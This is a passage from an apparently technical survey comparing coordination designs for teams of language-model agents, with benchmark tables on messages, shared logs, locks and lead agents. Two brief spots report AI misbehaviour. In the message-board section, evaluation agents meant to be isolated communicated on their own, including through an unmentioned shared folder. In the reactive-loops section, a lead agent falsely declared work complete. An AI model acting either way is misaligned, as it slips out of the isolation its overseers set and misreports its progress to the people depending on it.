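In both of those studies, the two agents were equals and the message channel was their only link. Many real teams have a lead agent that collects everyone's results, so a message tool may help them less. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested such teams on ProgramBench. In each of its 200 tasks, agents get a working program they can run and its documentation, but they can't read its source code. They have to write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests determine the score.

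The lead started up to five workers, gave each one an assignment, and received each worker's final report. In the comparison runs, every agent could also message any other agent that was still working. The experiment therefore measures the value of messages sent during the work, on top of assignments and reports. Samway and colleagues used three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, listed here from strongest to weakest: Sol, Terra, and Luna.

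The table covers teams with detailed instructions to plan, implement and verify. The last column gives the change in score after adding the tool, in points out of 100, with 95% intervals.

| Lead and workers | Worker messages the harness rejected | Worker questions the lead answered | Change in score |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sol with Sol | 1% | 74% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Terra with Terra | 0% | 28% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
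| Sol with Luna | 55% | 16% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra with Luna | 50% | 20% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna with Luna | 50% | 9% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

For Sol and Terra teams, the change was within the noise. All-Luna teams lost 7.1 points here and 4.4 with minimal instructions. Luna workers often passed the recipient under the wrong argument name or wrote to an agent that didn't exist, such as `agent_lead`. Failed calls can't explain the whole loss, because Luna workers under a Sol lead had just as many and those teams lost only 1.3 points. A strong lead may be better at working without its workers' messages, or at ignoring the unhelpful ones, but Samway and colleagues didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

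In the all-Sol teams, 84% of messages went from workers to the lead. Workers sent each other only 0.7 messages per task, and telling them to treat each other as collaborators raised that only to 1.0. With minimal instructions, a worker typically reported to the lead when it was 82% of the way through its job. The harness would have delivered the result soon afterward anyway, so a report that repeated it could add little.

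Sol workers' most common question was where to find the original program after a worker's build had overwritten it. The lead knew of a second copy and usually replied within seconds. The channel helped workers recover from damage they had done in their shared workspace, but write-protecting the original would have prevented that damage.

The tasks the lead gave its workers mattered much more than the extra channel. When workers only explored the program and planned, and the Sol lead wrote and checked all the code, the team scored 63.4 at $1.12 per task. When workers also helped write and check the code, the team scored 63.1 at $2.29 per task. A single Sol agent with the same detailed instructions scored 57.7 at $0.38 per task, so even the cheaper team cost about three times as much for a gain of 5.7 points.

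Planning workers ran the original program with different inputs and reported what it did. The lead could combine those reports without fitting together code by several authors. Adding more planning workers kept raising the score. With a Sol lead and cheap Luna workers, going from 2 to 16 planning workers raised the score by 2.2 points and increased the text returned to the lead from 17,000 to 75,000 characters. Going from 4 to 16 workers who wrote code changed the score by −1.5 points, which is within the noise.

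The advantage of planning depends on the task. On Commit0, where agents receive a library's file layout, empty functions and tests, delegating the coding helped most. These materials already provide much of the plan, so workers have less to discover.

### An optional message board

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which agents have something to discover and no code to merge. The study was a response to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during evaluations began communicating without being told to.

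Five copies of one model each worked on the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each function took six numbers, only three of which affected the output. For each function, an agent could choose eight inputs and see the outputs, then had to write code to predict the outputs for new inputs. Agents weren't told that the others had the same functions. In half of the runs, their instructions included an extra sentence announcing a shared message board. The sentence didn't mention other agents or ask anyone to communicate.

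The score for a function depends on the mean squared error (MSE) of the predictions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{MSE}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1. The functions are scaled so that always answering zero scores about 0.5.

Only three of the thirteen models gained substantially from the board. GPT-6 Astra improved by 0.104, GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.113, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 0.315 (95% interval 0.284 to 0.341). Gemini's rise, from 0.629 to 0.943, would mean cutting the error on a single function from 0.59 to 0.06. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never posted anything. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, and the four that never posted might behave differently with more.

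The number of messages doesn't explain the gains. Argon posted about 28 messages per run, roughly as many as Sol and fewer than Astra's 35. In the run that Eichhorn and colleagues examined most closely, Argon's agents communicated earlier. They asked each other to hold their queries, looked at the first results together, and then divided up the remaining inputs. In a matching Astra run, the agents began sharing results only after each had used seven of its eight queries, when they could pool their results but could hardly choose new inputs to fill the gaps.

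With Claude Fable 5.1, the five agents posted about five messages per run. Most agents checked an empty board, solved the problem alone and then posted a final summary that the others didn't read. The score rose by only 0.012.

Eichhorn and colleagues also varied the number of queries each agent could make per function. With 32 queries, the gains for Sol and Astra largely disappeared, presumably because an agent's own data was nearly sufficient. With only four, they also gained little, which is more surprising because five agents with four observations each have up to 20 between them, more than one agent gets from a budget of 16. But the agents tended to ask for general advice and rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions.

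Agents wrote much more once they recognised that they shared functions. With 16 queries, Sol agents posted about the same number of messages before first reading another agent's post, whether they shared all their functions or none. After that, they posted 32 messages per run if they shared all their functions and 8 if they shared none.

A separate experiment replaced the board with a note in a shared folder, in which a fictitious agent asked for data. The instructions didn't mention the folder or other agents, but Sol and Astra still wrote messages there in every run with four or eight queries. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. Leaving out a message tool therefore doesn't guarantee that agents with a shared folder will work separately.

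### Why pooling observations gains more than joint editing

If one Argon agent reports a hidden function's output for a certain input, that result is true for every agent, so another can add it to its own data without changing its plans or asking permission. Observations at different inputs can't conflict, and a late one is still useful until the recipient submits its answer.

An edit depends on other edits. A message about `isidentifier` helps B only if B reads it before writing the function, understands how it affects B's own request, and then does what the two agents agreed. If the message arrives after B has finished, B's code may already contradict the design it describes.

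A rough calculation shows how differently the two kinds of work respond to an unreliable channel. Let $r$ be the chance that an agent reads a message in time and uses it correctly. Five agents with eight distinct observations each could give one of them, on average,

$$8 + 32r$$

observations. If two agents must instead match on $d$ independent decisions, each of which requires a successful message, the chance that their code fits together is

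$$r^d$$

With $r = 0.5$, an agent in the pool has 24 observations, three times as many as it would have alone, so half the messages are enough for a large gain from pooling. At the same $r$, two editors with three decisions to match succeed only 12.5% of the time, because one missing message can make joint editing fail.

ParallACT's channels helped open-weight models more on complementary tasks, where the agents mainly had to agree on an interface, than on contradictory ones. Listening during the work helped in the AgentRadio experiment, where agents investigated code but weren't allowed to change it. DeLM, a system that lets agents reuse each other's discoveries about one software fault, also relies on findings that several agents can use.

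Pooling still requires collecting the observations and combining them correctly, which the agents in Silo-Bench often failed to do. Having only some of the observations can still improve a prediction, but computing an exact sum requires all of them.

None of the four studies compared pooling and joint editing with the same models and channel, so some of the difference may come from the models. The function experiment was also unusually favourable to messages. The observations had no errors, posting carried no penalty beyond the tokens it used, and no agent had a reason to mislead another. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and copies may recognise each other's plans and data formats more easily than different models would. Eichhorn and colleagues didn't test whether Argon would do as well with four partners that post only when they have finished.

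## How agents coordinate through shared state

Gemini's agents pooled their observations on the message board, which was a shared store because any agent could read any post. Speech researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system around such a store in the 1970s.

### Hearsay-II and Linda

Hearsay-II recognised connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes it as a set of independent programs called knowledge sources. One grouped sounds into syllables, another proposed words, and another checked whether the words formed a phrase. They never called each other. Each wrote its hypotheses on a common blackboard and rated how credible they were. A hypothesis might be that a certain word occurred between two points in the recording.

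The system worked in a cycle:

1. A knowledge source adds a hypothesis, such as a syllable.
2. A monitor notices the change and queues the knowledge sources that respond to syllables, including the one that proposes words.
3. A scheduler estimates how useful each queued action would be and runs the most promising one.
4. That action changes the blackboard, and the cycle starts again.

Changes to the blackboard determined which programs were candidates to run, and a central scheduler chose among them. By contrast, the shared-state pattern that Anthropic describes for today's agents has no central coordinator, so the agents choose their own work.

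Hearsay-II could also keep competing hypotheses. If a speaker might have said either "till" or "tell", both words stayed on the blackboard until other evidence favoured one. Agents working on code can't do this as easily, because they have to choose whether a function such as `price(item)` returns a number or a pair.

A second ancestor is Linda, a programming language that Gelernter introduced in *Generative Communication in Linda* in 1985. Linda programs share a "tuple space", a store of short ordered lists. Harvey Mudd College's *Linda, Javaspaces, etc*, a set of teaching slides, likens it to the blackboard and lists its operations. In the online shop, three of them might look like this:

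```
out("task", "invoice-page")          # A adds a piece of work
in("task", ?name)                    # B removes one, or waits until there is one
rd("interface", "price", ?returns)   # C reads a fact and leaves it there
```

`in` removes the tuple it returns, so two agents can't take the same task. The tuple space also outlasts the programs that use it (Carriero and Gelernter, *Linda in Context*, 1989), so an agent that starts next week can still read what A wrote today.

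### Reading, claiming, publishing and correcting

Today's agents do much the same with files and databases. Suppose D, which is writing the refunds page, has just finished a task and returns to the shared store. It goes through up to five operations:

- **Read what is new.** D asks for the entries added since its last visit and finds A's note that `price(item)` returns a pair.
- **Claim a task.** D marks "refund totals" as its own. The store must let only one agent succeed.
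- **Work privately.** D edits its own copy of the code, so B and C don't read half-finished work.
- **Publish the result.** D adds its code and a note on what changed, ideally with the version of `price(item)` it relied on.
- **Correct an earlier entry.** D finds that the function returns nothing for discontinued items, so it changes A's note or adds a new one that replaces it.

The usual stores differ mainly in how they handle claims and corrections.

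| Store | Claiming a task | Correcting an entry | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shared files | Create a file named after the task | Overwrite the text | Two agents can write at once |
| Code repository | Add a claim file and upload it | Upload a new version; the old one stays in the history | Others see nothing until they download it |
| Database | Change the task's row in one indivisible step | Change the row | Someone has to design the fields in advance |
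| Append-only log | Add a claim; the earliest one counts | Add an entry that replaces the old one | Readers must work out which entries still hold |
| Task queue | Take the next item | Add a new item | It holds work to do, with little room for findings |

### Three ways to get it wrong

A stale read occurs when an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it. For example, B might read `interfaces.md` before A updates the price entry, then work from the old entry. Conventional programs also act on stale data, but usually for only a fraction of a second, while an agent may work from a single reading for an hour.

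In a lost update, one agent erases another's change without meaning to. Here A and D both edit `interfaces.md`:

| Time | What happens | What the file says about `price(item)` |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 12:00 | A reads the file | Returns a number |
| 12:01 | D reads the file | Returns a number |
| 12:04 | A saves the file with its new price entry | Returns a pair |
| 12:05 | D saves the file with a new entry for refunds | Returns a number |

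D accidentally overwrote the price entry because it saved the whole file as it had read it four minutes earlier. If B opens the file at 12:10, it gets the wrong interface even though it checked at the right time. An editing tool that replaces only one passage would prevent this, unless both agents were changing the same passage.

The third fault is duplicated work. B and D both need a function that turns `(20.0, "EUR")` into "20.00 EUR", and each writes one. Nothing breaks until someone changes the rounding in one copy and the invoices no longer match the refunds. Carlini found that code written by language models often reimplements existing functions, so he assigned one of his agents to merge duplicates.

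### Locks

A lock lets only one agent at a time use a record. With a lock on `interfaces.md`, D would have waited at 12:01 until A saved its change, and would then have read the new price entry.

The cost is waiting. If a task takes time $T$ and the agent holds the lock for $h$ of it, then however many agents there are, their combined speed can't exceed that of

$$\frac{T}{h}$$

agents that never wait. If tasks take ten minutes and each agent holds the lock for four of them, the limit is 2.5 agents.

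Cursor, which makes a coding tool, seems to have hit this limit while building a web browser with large groups of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first design, in which agents of equal rank shared one file. Each agent locked the file, checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. The formula gives the same result if agents hold the lock for a third to a half of their working time.

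Some agents forgot to release the lock, some failed while holding it, and some changed the file without taking it. Better prompts didn't help. A harness could avoid these faults by taking the lock, saving the change and releasing the lock within one tool call, so that no model holds a lock while it reasons. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory*, which describes a team of agents that keeps its memory in a repository, recommends moving rules into code wherever a prompt isn't reliable enough.

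Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, measured how much locks limited parallel work in Hearsay-II by simulating the system on several processors. With locks and 16 processors, it did the work of 5.6 fully used ones. Without locks, and with as many processors as it could use, it did the work of 14.7. The second figure is an upper bound, because a real system without locks could corrupt its data.

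Knowledge sources had to wait for a lock in at most 6% of attempts. But each wait lasted about two seconds, nearly as long as a knowledge source's average run, because each one locked a whole region of the blackboard for its entire run. For language-model agents, too, holding locks for less time probably matters more than making collisions rarer.

### Version checks

With a version check, agents don't wait for each other. D marks its change as based on version 7 of the file. If A has saved version 8 in the meantime, the store rejects D's change, and D has to read the file again and redo its edit.

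The cost is repeated work. Suppose $n$ agents each save changes at random times, at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute, and each takes $w$ minutes between reading the file and saving it. The chance that an agent's first attempt succeeds is

$$e^{-(n-1)\lambda w}$$

Suppose 20 agents each save a change to the same file every ten minutes. If an agent saves one minute after reading the file, there is a 15% chance that no other agent has saved in between. If it saves after five seconds, the chance is 85%. An agent should therefore decide what to write first, then reread the file just before saving. Giving each function its own record also helps, because then only changes to the same record can collide.

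A version check on `interfaces.md` wouldn't protect the invoice page, though. B writes to the invoice page, which nobody else has changed, so the store accepts B's work even though B read an old interface. To catch this, the harness would have to check the version of everything B relied on. In Hearsay-II, a knowledge source could tag the data it depended on, and the system sent it a message if another program changed that data. Fennell and Lesser found that tags obstructed other programs less than locks on whole regions did, but took more computing and were harder to program.

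### What replaced Cursor's shared file

Cursor replaced its locks with version checks. The new system was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without making progress. Protecting the file better couldn't fix this, because no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole.

Cursor then separated planning from coding. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which a planner creates tasks and can start further planners for parts of the project. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, its planner receives a report of the result and any concerns or discoveries. Hundreds of workers ran at once for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In January, Cursor's chief executive said that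 the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (2026).

Cursor kept shared state for the code, in a repository that all the workers used, but it stopped letting equal agents choose their own work from a common file. It also dropped a rule that every change had to be fully correct before an agent could save it. Under that rule, one small error stopped the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release.

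Cursor changed its models and prompts along the way and published no comparison of the designs on the same task. Its account is good evidence that the shared file failed as Cursor built it, but it can't show how much of the later success came from the planners.

### Separate copies and merging

The 16 agents that built Carlini's C compiler coordinated through a Git repository, without a planner or messages. Git is a program that records versions of code and combines changes from different people.

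To claim a task, an agent added a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks` and uploaded it. Git rejects an upload from a copy that lacks the latest changes, so if two agents claimed the same task, the second found the first one's file and had to pick another task. After claiming a task, an agent worked on its own copy, downloaded the others' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. According to slides from a UT Austin course, any indivisible way to claim a task will work with any way to keep the agents' files apart. Agents in the course claim tasks with the command that creates a folder.

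Agents that work on separate copies put off coordinating until they merge their changes. Carlini reports that conflicts were frequent but that the agents could resolve them. This seems at odds with ParallACT, where changes that worked separately often failed once combined. A likely reason is that in ParallACT the researchers combined the two sets of changes afterwards, while each of Carlini's agents could see the others' finished code when it merged its own. That makes each merge a small hand-off, the arrangement that worked best for two agents in ParallACT.

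A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program, as happened in many of ParallACT's failures, so someone has to test the combined code. Late in the compiler project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic tests to keep such changes out.

### Records that only grow

In an append-only log, agents add entries and never change or delete them, so no agent can erase another's work. But the log keeps growing. If 20 agents each add a 100-token entry every ten minutes, it reaches 96,000 tokens in eight hours. An agent that joins at that point has to read all of it, search it or trust a summary. Cursor told its agents to rewrite their notes often instead of appending to them.

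The CALM theorem, by Hellerstein and Alvaro, describes when adding is enough. It concerns programs spread over several computers that may receive the same facts in different orders. Such a program can reach a consistent result without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, which means that new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. If $Q(S)$ stands for the conclusions from a set of facts $S$, then for any larger set $T$

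$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; Q(S) \subseteq Q(T)$$

The conclusion "at least one page calls `price(item)`" is monotonic, because once one log entry establishes it, no later entry about another page can undo it. "No page still expects a plain number" isn't monotonic, because a later entry may be about a page that does. To conclude this safely, an agent has to know that no such entry is still on its way, which takes coordination.

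Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to language-model agents that planned trips with an append-only notebook. The notebook reduced hallucination errors by 18%, and he argues that it worked without locks because agents only added to it. His argument holds for the notebook but not for the travel plan. If an agent adds a hotel bill that takes the trip over budget, the conclusion "this plan is affordable" must be withdrawn. An append-only log ensures that $S$ only grows, but it doesn't make $Q$ monotonic.

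A correction has the same effect, because agents should stop believing the entry it replaces, even though that entry stays in the log.

The theorem also assumes that the same facts always lead to the same conclusions. A language model may misread an entry, overlook it in a long log, or answer differently when the entries come in another order. Two agents can therefore have identical logs and still disagree about what `price(item)` returns. A designer can use the theorem to determine when the data needs no coordination, but not to guarantee that the agents will agree.

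Agents can freely add measurements and test results to shared state, as the Gemini agents did with their observations. They need a lock, a version check or an agent in charge when they claim tasks, settle which version of an interface is current or decide that a job is finished, because these all depend on what other agents haven't done.

### Traces in the work itself

Agents can also coordinate by responding to changes in the work, without writing notes to each other. Biologists call this stigmergy, from the Greek for "mark" and "work". As the newsletter fffej recounts, Pierre-Paul Grassé explained in 1959 how termites build mounds without a leader or a plan. One termite drops a pellet of soil, and the changed mound prompts the next termite to act.

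Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, writes the process as

$$m_{t+1} = D(U(m_t, a_t))$$

Here $m_t$ is the state of the shared medium, $a_t$ is an agent's action, $U$ is the change the action makes, and $D$ is any decay that follows. An ant's scent trail decays unless ants renew it. In software $D$ usually leaves the state unchanged, so a claim file left by a crashed agent blocks its task until someone deletes the file. Having claims expire after an hour, for example, prevents an indefinite block, but a slow agent may then lose its task to another while still working on it.

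Carlini's agents used failing tests as traces. Each agent picked a different failing test, and making it pass changed which tests were left for the others. This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a small random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the selected files. Each agent got a different selection, so the agents found different bugs. Some files failed only in pairs, and finding those pairs took a further search.

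*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes ten Thoughtworks engineers who found their agents using written plans in a similar way. The team spent four days building a system that helps airlines recover from disruptions. Their agents kept plans in the shared repository and marked each step as they worked. To catch faults early, the engineers told the agents to upload their changes continually, so every agent also received the others' latest plans.

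One agent was writing a search for possible recovery plans. The search needed a program to check whether a plan was valid, which another agent was writing. Each agent could see from the other's work plan which steps were in progress and avoid them. When the checker was ready, the search agent received notes on how the checker worked and could connect it to the search. The engineers noticed this and began telling agents to watch the repository for work they needed.

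The frequent uploads overloaded the system that tested every change, so the team had agents upload only larger, finished pieces. That ended the regular progress reports. Edwards-Alexander concludes that agents should have a channel separate from the code, and he doubts that he could reliably prompt the same behaviour again. He reports no comparison with agents that couldn't see each other's plans, but his account shows that a rule for handling code can change what agents know about each other.

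### Reactive loops and stopping rules

Agents that respond to whatever appears in a shared store can keep prompting each other indefinitely. Suppose agent A writes that `price(item)` returns nothing for discontinued items. Agent C reads this and adds that the tests should cover such items. A then suggests testing items without a currency too, which prompts another entry from C. Each entry is sensible, but no agent changes the code or the tests.

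Anthropic calls this a reactive loop and considers it harder to fix than duplicated work or simultaneous writes, which have standard remedies. A lock doesn't help, because the agents are taking turns correctly. Without a stopping rule, the system may run indefinitely or stop only when an agent's context window fills up.

Anthropic suggests three rules for ending the loop. The first is a time budget, which always ends the loop but can cut off useful work. The second is to stop after a set number of cycles without a new finding, but then something has to judge whether an entry is new or only reworded. The third is to let one agent decide when the store contains a good enough answer, but that agent may stop too soon. In an intermediate version of Cursor's system, the lead agent sometimes declared the work complete when it wasn't.

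Hearsay-II had a knowledge source called STOP, which ended the run when a complete sentence had a high enough rating or when the system had used up its resources. The first condition was possible because every hypothesis had a numerical rating. Entries by language-model agents rarely have a comparable score, but in a software project, the system can count passing tests, and an agent can't increase that count by rewording a comment.

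A harness can also prevent some loops from starting. Hearsay-II's knowledge sources responded only to particular kinds of change on the blackboard. If the shop's harness started agents for new code and failed tests but not for comments, A's suggestion wouldn't start C, and C would read it the next time it had a test to write.

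## Shared state compared with messages and with a lead agent

The most detailed tests of shared state against messages and lead agents use DeLM, a system that Mao, Gu and colleagues at Stanford describe in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*.

### A log, a queue and no lead agent

DeLM runs two or four agents on the same task, each with its own copy of the files. The agents share an append-only log and a task queue, which they use through ordinary shell commands.

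Log entries come in three types. A FACT records a finding that observations support, a FAIL records an approach or hypothesis that turned out to be wrong, and a completion summary reports a finished piece of work. FACT and FAIL entries also state where they apply and what they are based on. In the online shop, agent A's entry might look like this:

```
FACT    price(item) returns (amount, currency)
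scope   every page that calls price()
basis   ran price("mug") and got (20.0, "EUR")
files   price.py
```

The log doesn't include the text of `price.py`. DeLM keeps a snapshot of the file, and B can look at the changes or copy the file into its own workspace. If B's copy contains edits that DeLM can't account for, DeLM won't overwrite it, and B has to reconcile the two versions. When B reads the log, it gets only what was added since it last read it. The log averaged under 15,000 tokens by the end of a task. Reading it accounted for 2–4% of the total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 8–18% with GPT-6 Astra.

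The first agent starts the queue by reserving part of the job and posting other parts for its peers. Any agent can then add an item or claim an open one. The first agent to claim an item gets it, and an agent can hold only one unfinished claim. The queue shows who owns each item, and DeLM tracks whether each agent is starting, running or finished. If A claims the price function and then stops, B builds it from whatever A has shared. A stopped agent's claim therefore can't block a task, whereas an abandoned claim file in a simpler store can.

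No agent has the job of checking the others. An agent that finds a defect in a shared result can't edit the entry, so it adds a FAIL, which stays open until someone deals with it. Every agent submits a complete solution, but first it rereads the log and resolves any open failure that affects that solution.

Mao and colleagues designed DeLM to reduce what they call bubbles, the time agents spend waiting or repeating each other's work. On a task to build the hardware of a retro games console, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. Four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. On an optical design task, one DeLM agent saw that another had just claimed the same search, so it stopped its own and returned to a different part of the design.

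### Ten long tasks

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work in a live terminal. They compared it with Codex and Claude Code, each with and without an instruction to use subagents, and with AOrchestra, a research system whose lead agent creates specialised subagents as needed. The table gives averages over three runs and, for accuracy, the standard deviation between runs.

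| System | Accuracy | Minutes | Cost per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | | | |
| Codex | 71.7% ± 11.6 | 26.9 | $9.01 |
| Codex with subagents | 71.7% ± 11.7 | 20.0 | $25.80 |
| AOrchestra | 70.0% ± 5.0 | 25.8 | $11.94 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% ± 13.2 | 17.5 | $13.65 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% ± 12.3 | 13.2 | $23.90 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | |
| Claude Code | 81.7% ± 2.9 | 130.8 | $20.31 |
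| Claude Code with subagents | 80.0% ± 5.0 | 138.6 | $30.88 |
| AOrchestra | 76.7% ± 5.8 | 157.2 | $24.22 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3% ± 3.3 | 64.8 | $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 89.2% ± 5.2 | 52.5 | $29.98 |

With two agents, DeLM was faster and more accurate than every baseline. It cost less than a single agent with Opus but 50% more with Astra. With four agents, it was faster still but three to four points less accurate than with two. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to each agent building less of its own solution, so that a defect in one shared part can spoil several submissions.

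The time savings are far larger than the variation between runs, but the accuracy gains are less certain. With Astra, DeLM leads Codex by 13 points, with a standard error of about 10 points. With Opus, the lead is 12 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. Neither standard error includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. There are only ten tasks, so each one accounts for ten points of accuracy.

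The way Mao and colleagues chose the tasks may also slightly exaggerate DeLM's speedup. They selected tasks on which Codex with Astra took between 15 minutes and an hour. If they used the same runs as the baseline, as the matching average of 26.91 minutes suggests, the sample probably includes some tasks on which Codex was slow by chance. This can't explain the larger speedup with Opus.

Accuracy is the average over all submissions, so DeLM's score doesn't benefit from picking the better of two attempts. Mao and colleagues also report a cost per submission, which is the total cost divided by the number of agents, or $6.83 for DeLM with Astra. But someone who needs one working program has to pay the full $13.65 and then choose between two.

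The software running lead agents caused some of their failures. On ten tasks from DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long programming jobs, telling Claude Code to use subagents lowered its accuracy from 71.7% to 50.0%. Most of the failed runs ended with an empty patch or a timeout. Often the main agent had delayed its final commit to wait for subagents, and Claude Code by default ends the session after 600 seconds of continuous waiting. With a longer limit, some of those runs might have succeeded, though probably not enough to match DeLM's 88.3%.

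### Direct messages in place of the log

To find out which parts of DeLM matter, Mao and colleagues removed them one at a time from the two-agent version and reran the Terminal-Bench tasks. In one variant, they replaced the log with messages between the agents. This is the most direct available comparison of shared state with messages. The table gives the speed relative to one agent working alone.

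| Version with two agents | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full DeLM | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Direct messages instead of the log | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Agents share only finished work | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents can't see what the other is doing | 0.87 | 0.82 |

With direct messages, two Opus agents took about 127 minutes, almost as long as one agent, instead of 65.

Hiding what the other agent was doing slowed the teams more than removing the log did. Agents claimed overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it. Holding back partial results also removed the whole speedup, because an agent that needed part of its peer's work had to wait for all of it. A message system could supply both the claims and the partial results. The harness could notify every agent of each new claim, and A could send B a rough version of the price function before finishing it.

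Removing any one of the mechanisms eliminates nearly all of the speedup, so the table can't be used to assign each mechanism a share of it.

It's less clear what the messages lacked. Mao and colleagues say that messages don't build up into a lasting record that agents can revisit and correct. But a message stays in the recipient's conversation, at least until the harness shortens it. With only two agents, every message reaches the whole team, so the test leaves out what may be the best argument for a store, which is that A doesn't have to know who needs the news.

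Access to shared files may explain the difference. In 720 agent runs on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, DeLM agents copied shared files 5,237 times, and in 80% of the runs an agent later copied a newer version of a file it already had. Mao and colleagues' one-sentence description of the message variant doesn't specify whether agents could still attach files or how messages reached them. In ParallACT, where the shared file mostly held the same kind of text as the inboxes, the two channels didn't differ significantly.

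*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as a general problem. Citing work by Ao and colleagues, it argues that most comparisons of multi-agent designs can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of changing what information agents can reach. A clean test would hold the information and the communication budget fixed. According to the paper, no known published study had done this by May 2026. DeLM's message variant probably doesn't either.

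DeLM kept most of its accuracy gain when any one mechanism was removed, which suggests that most of the gain does not depend on the log. With Astra, direct messages lowered accuracy by 3 points, the largest drop of any variant with that model. The drop is well within the noise, and the team still scored 82%, ten points above Codex. With Opus, the worst variant scored 90%, eight points above Claude Code.

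One possible source of the difference is the prompt. Mao and colleagues say that the systems differ only in how their agents coordinate. But DeLM's agents received long instructions on planning for speed, taking measurements, checking requirements and deciding when to submit, while Codex and Claude Code received only the task and at most one sentence about subagents. The instructions alone don't seem to make agents faster, since the variants presumably kept most of them and still lost the speedup. They could well make agents more accurate, though.

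### Notes for oneself and notes for others

A shared store lets an agent look up its own earlier work as well as other agents' work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two benefits. In its system, ScaleMAS, agents publish short notes on completed work and list the earlier notes they built on. Other agents search the notes by content or open them by address. Each search returns only a fixed number of results, so the amount an agent reads per search doesn't grow with the team.

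ScaleMAS ranks a note $m$ for a query $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q,m) = s_m + \frac{\text{Rel}(q,m)}{\max_{m'} \text{Rel}(q,m')}$$

The fraction measures how well the words match, with 1 for the best match. The weight $s_m$, between 0 and 1, rises when another note cites $m$ and decays over time, so notes that agents keep citing move up the list.

Qi and colleagues ran four agents on the small model Qwen3.5-9B with no store, with a store in which each agent could read only its own notes, and with the shared store.

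| Percentage solved | No store | Private notes | Shared notes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 38.0 | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| FATE-M (computer-checked proofs) | 36.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 68.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| Contradiction Audit (conflicts in documentation) | 8.1 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

On the research questions, half of the gain came from private notes, which a single agent could keep just as well. On the software faults, 8 of the 12 points came from reading other agents' notes. But no version sent the same notes as messages, so the experiment measures the value of sharing notes without comparing shared state with messages.

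The comparison with messages used a debate in which every agent reads everything the others produce. Increasing the number of agents from two to sixteen raised the tokens used per research question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, but accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. ScaleMAS's accuracy rose from 38% with one agent to 65% with sixteen. The difference was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 5. Eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8% and eight debaters scored 73.0%, using about the same number of tokens. A stronger model probably copes better with reading so much text from other agents.

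This mostly tests reading selectively against reading everything. A shared store helps much less if agents can't tell which entries are worth reading. When Qi and colleagues removed the citation weight and ranked notes only by matching words, the score of eight Qwen agents on the research questions fell from 60.0% to 40.8%.

DeLM did badly in the same experiments. Sixteen DeLM agents answered 26% of the research questions, a smaller share than four agents answered working independently. On Contradiction Audit, DeLM scored no higher than 7% at any size up to 128 agents. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the growing shared log and connect it to earlier findings, including those of Kim and colleagues, that larger teams can do worse.

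The results don't necessarily contradict Stanford's. Most of them come from a model with 9 billion parameters, while the Terminal-Bench results come from frontier models on long programming tasks. Qi and colleagues may also have tested an earlier version of DeLM. In June, Stanford's project page described a "shared, verified context", but the current version leaves checking to the agents. Still, the results suggest that what works for two or four strong agents may not work for a hundred weak ones.

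### Coordination by pressure

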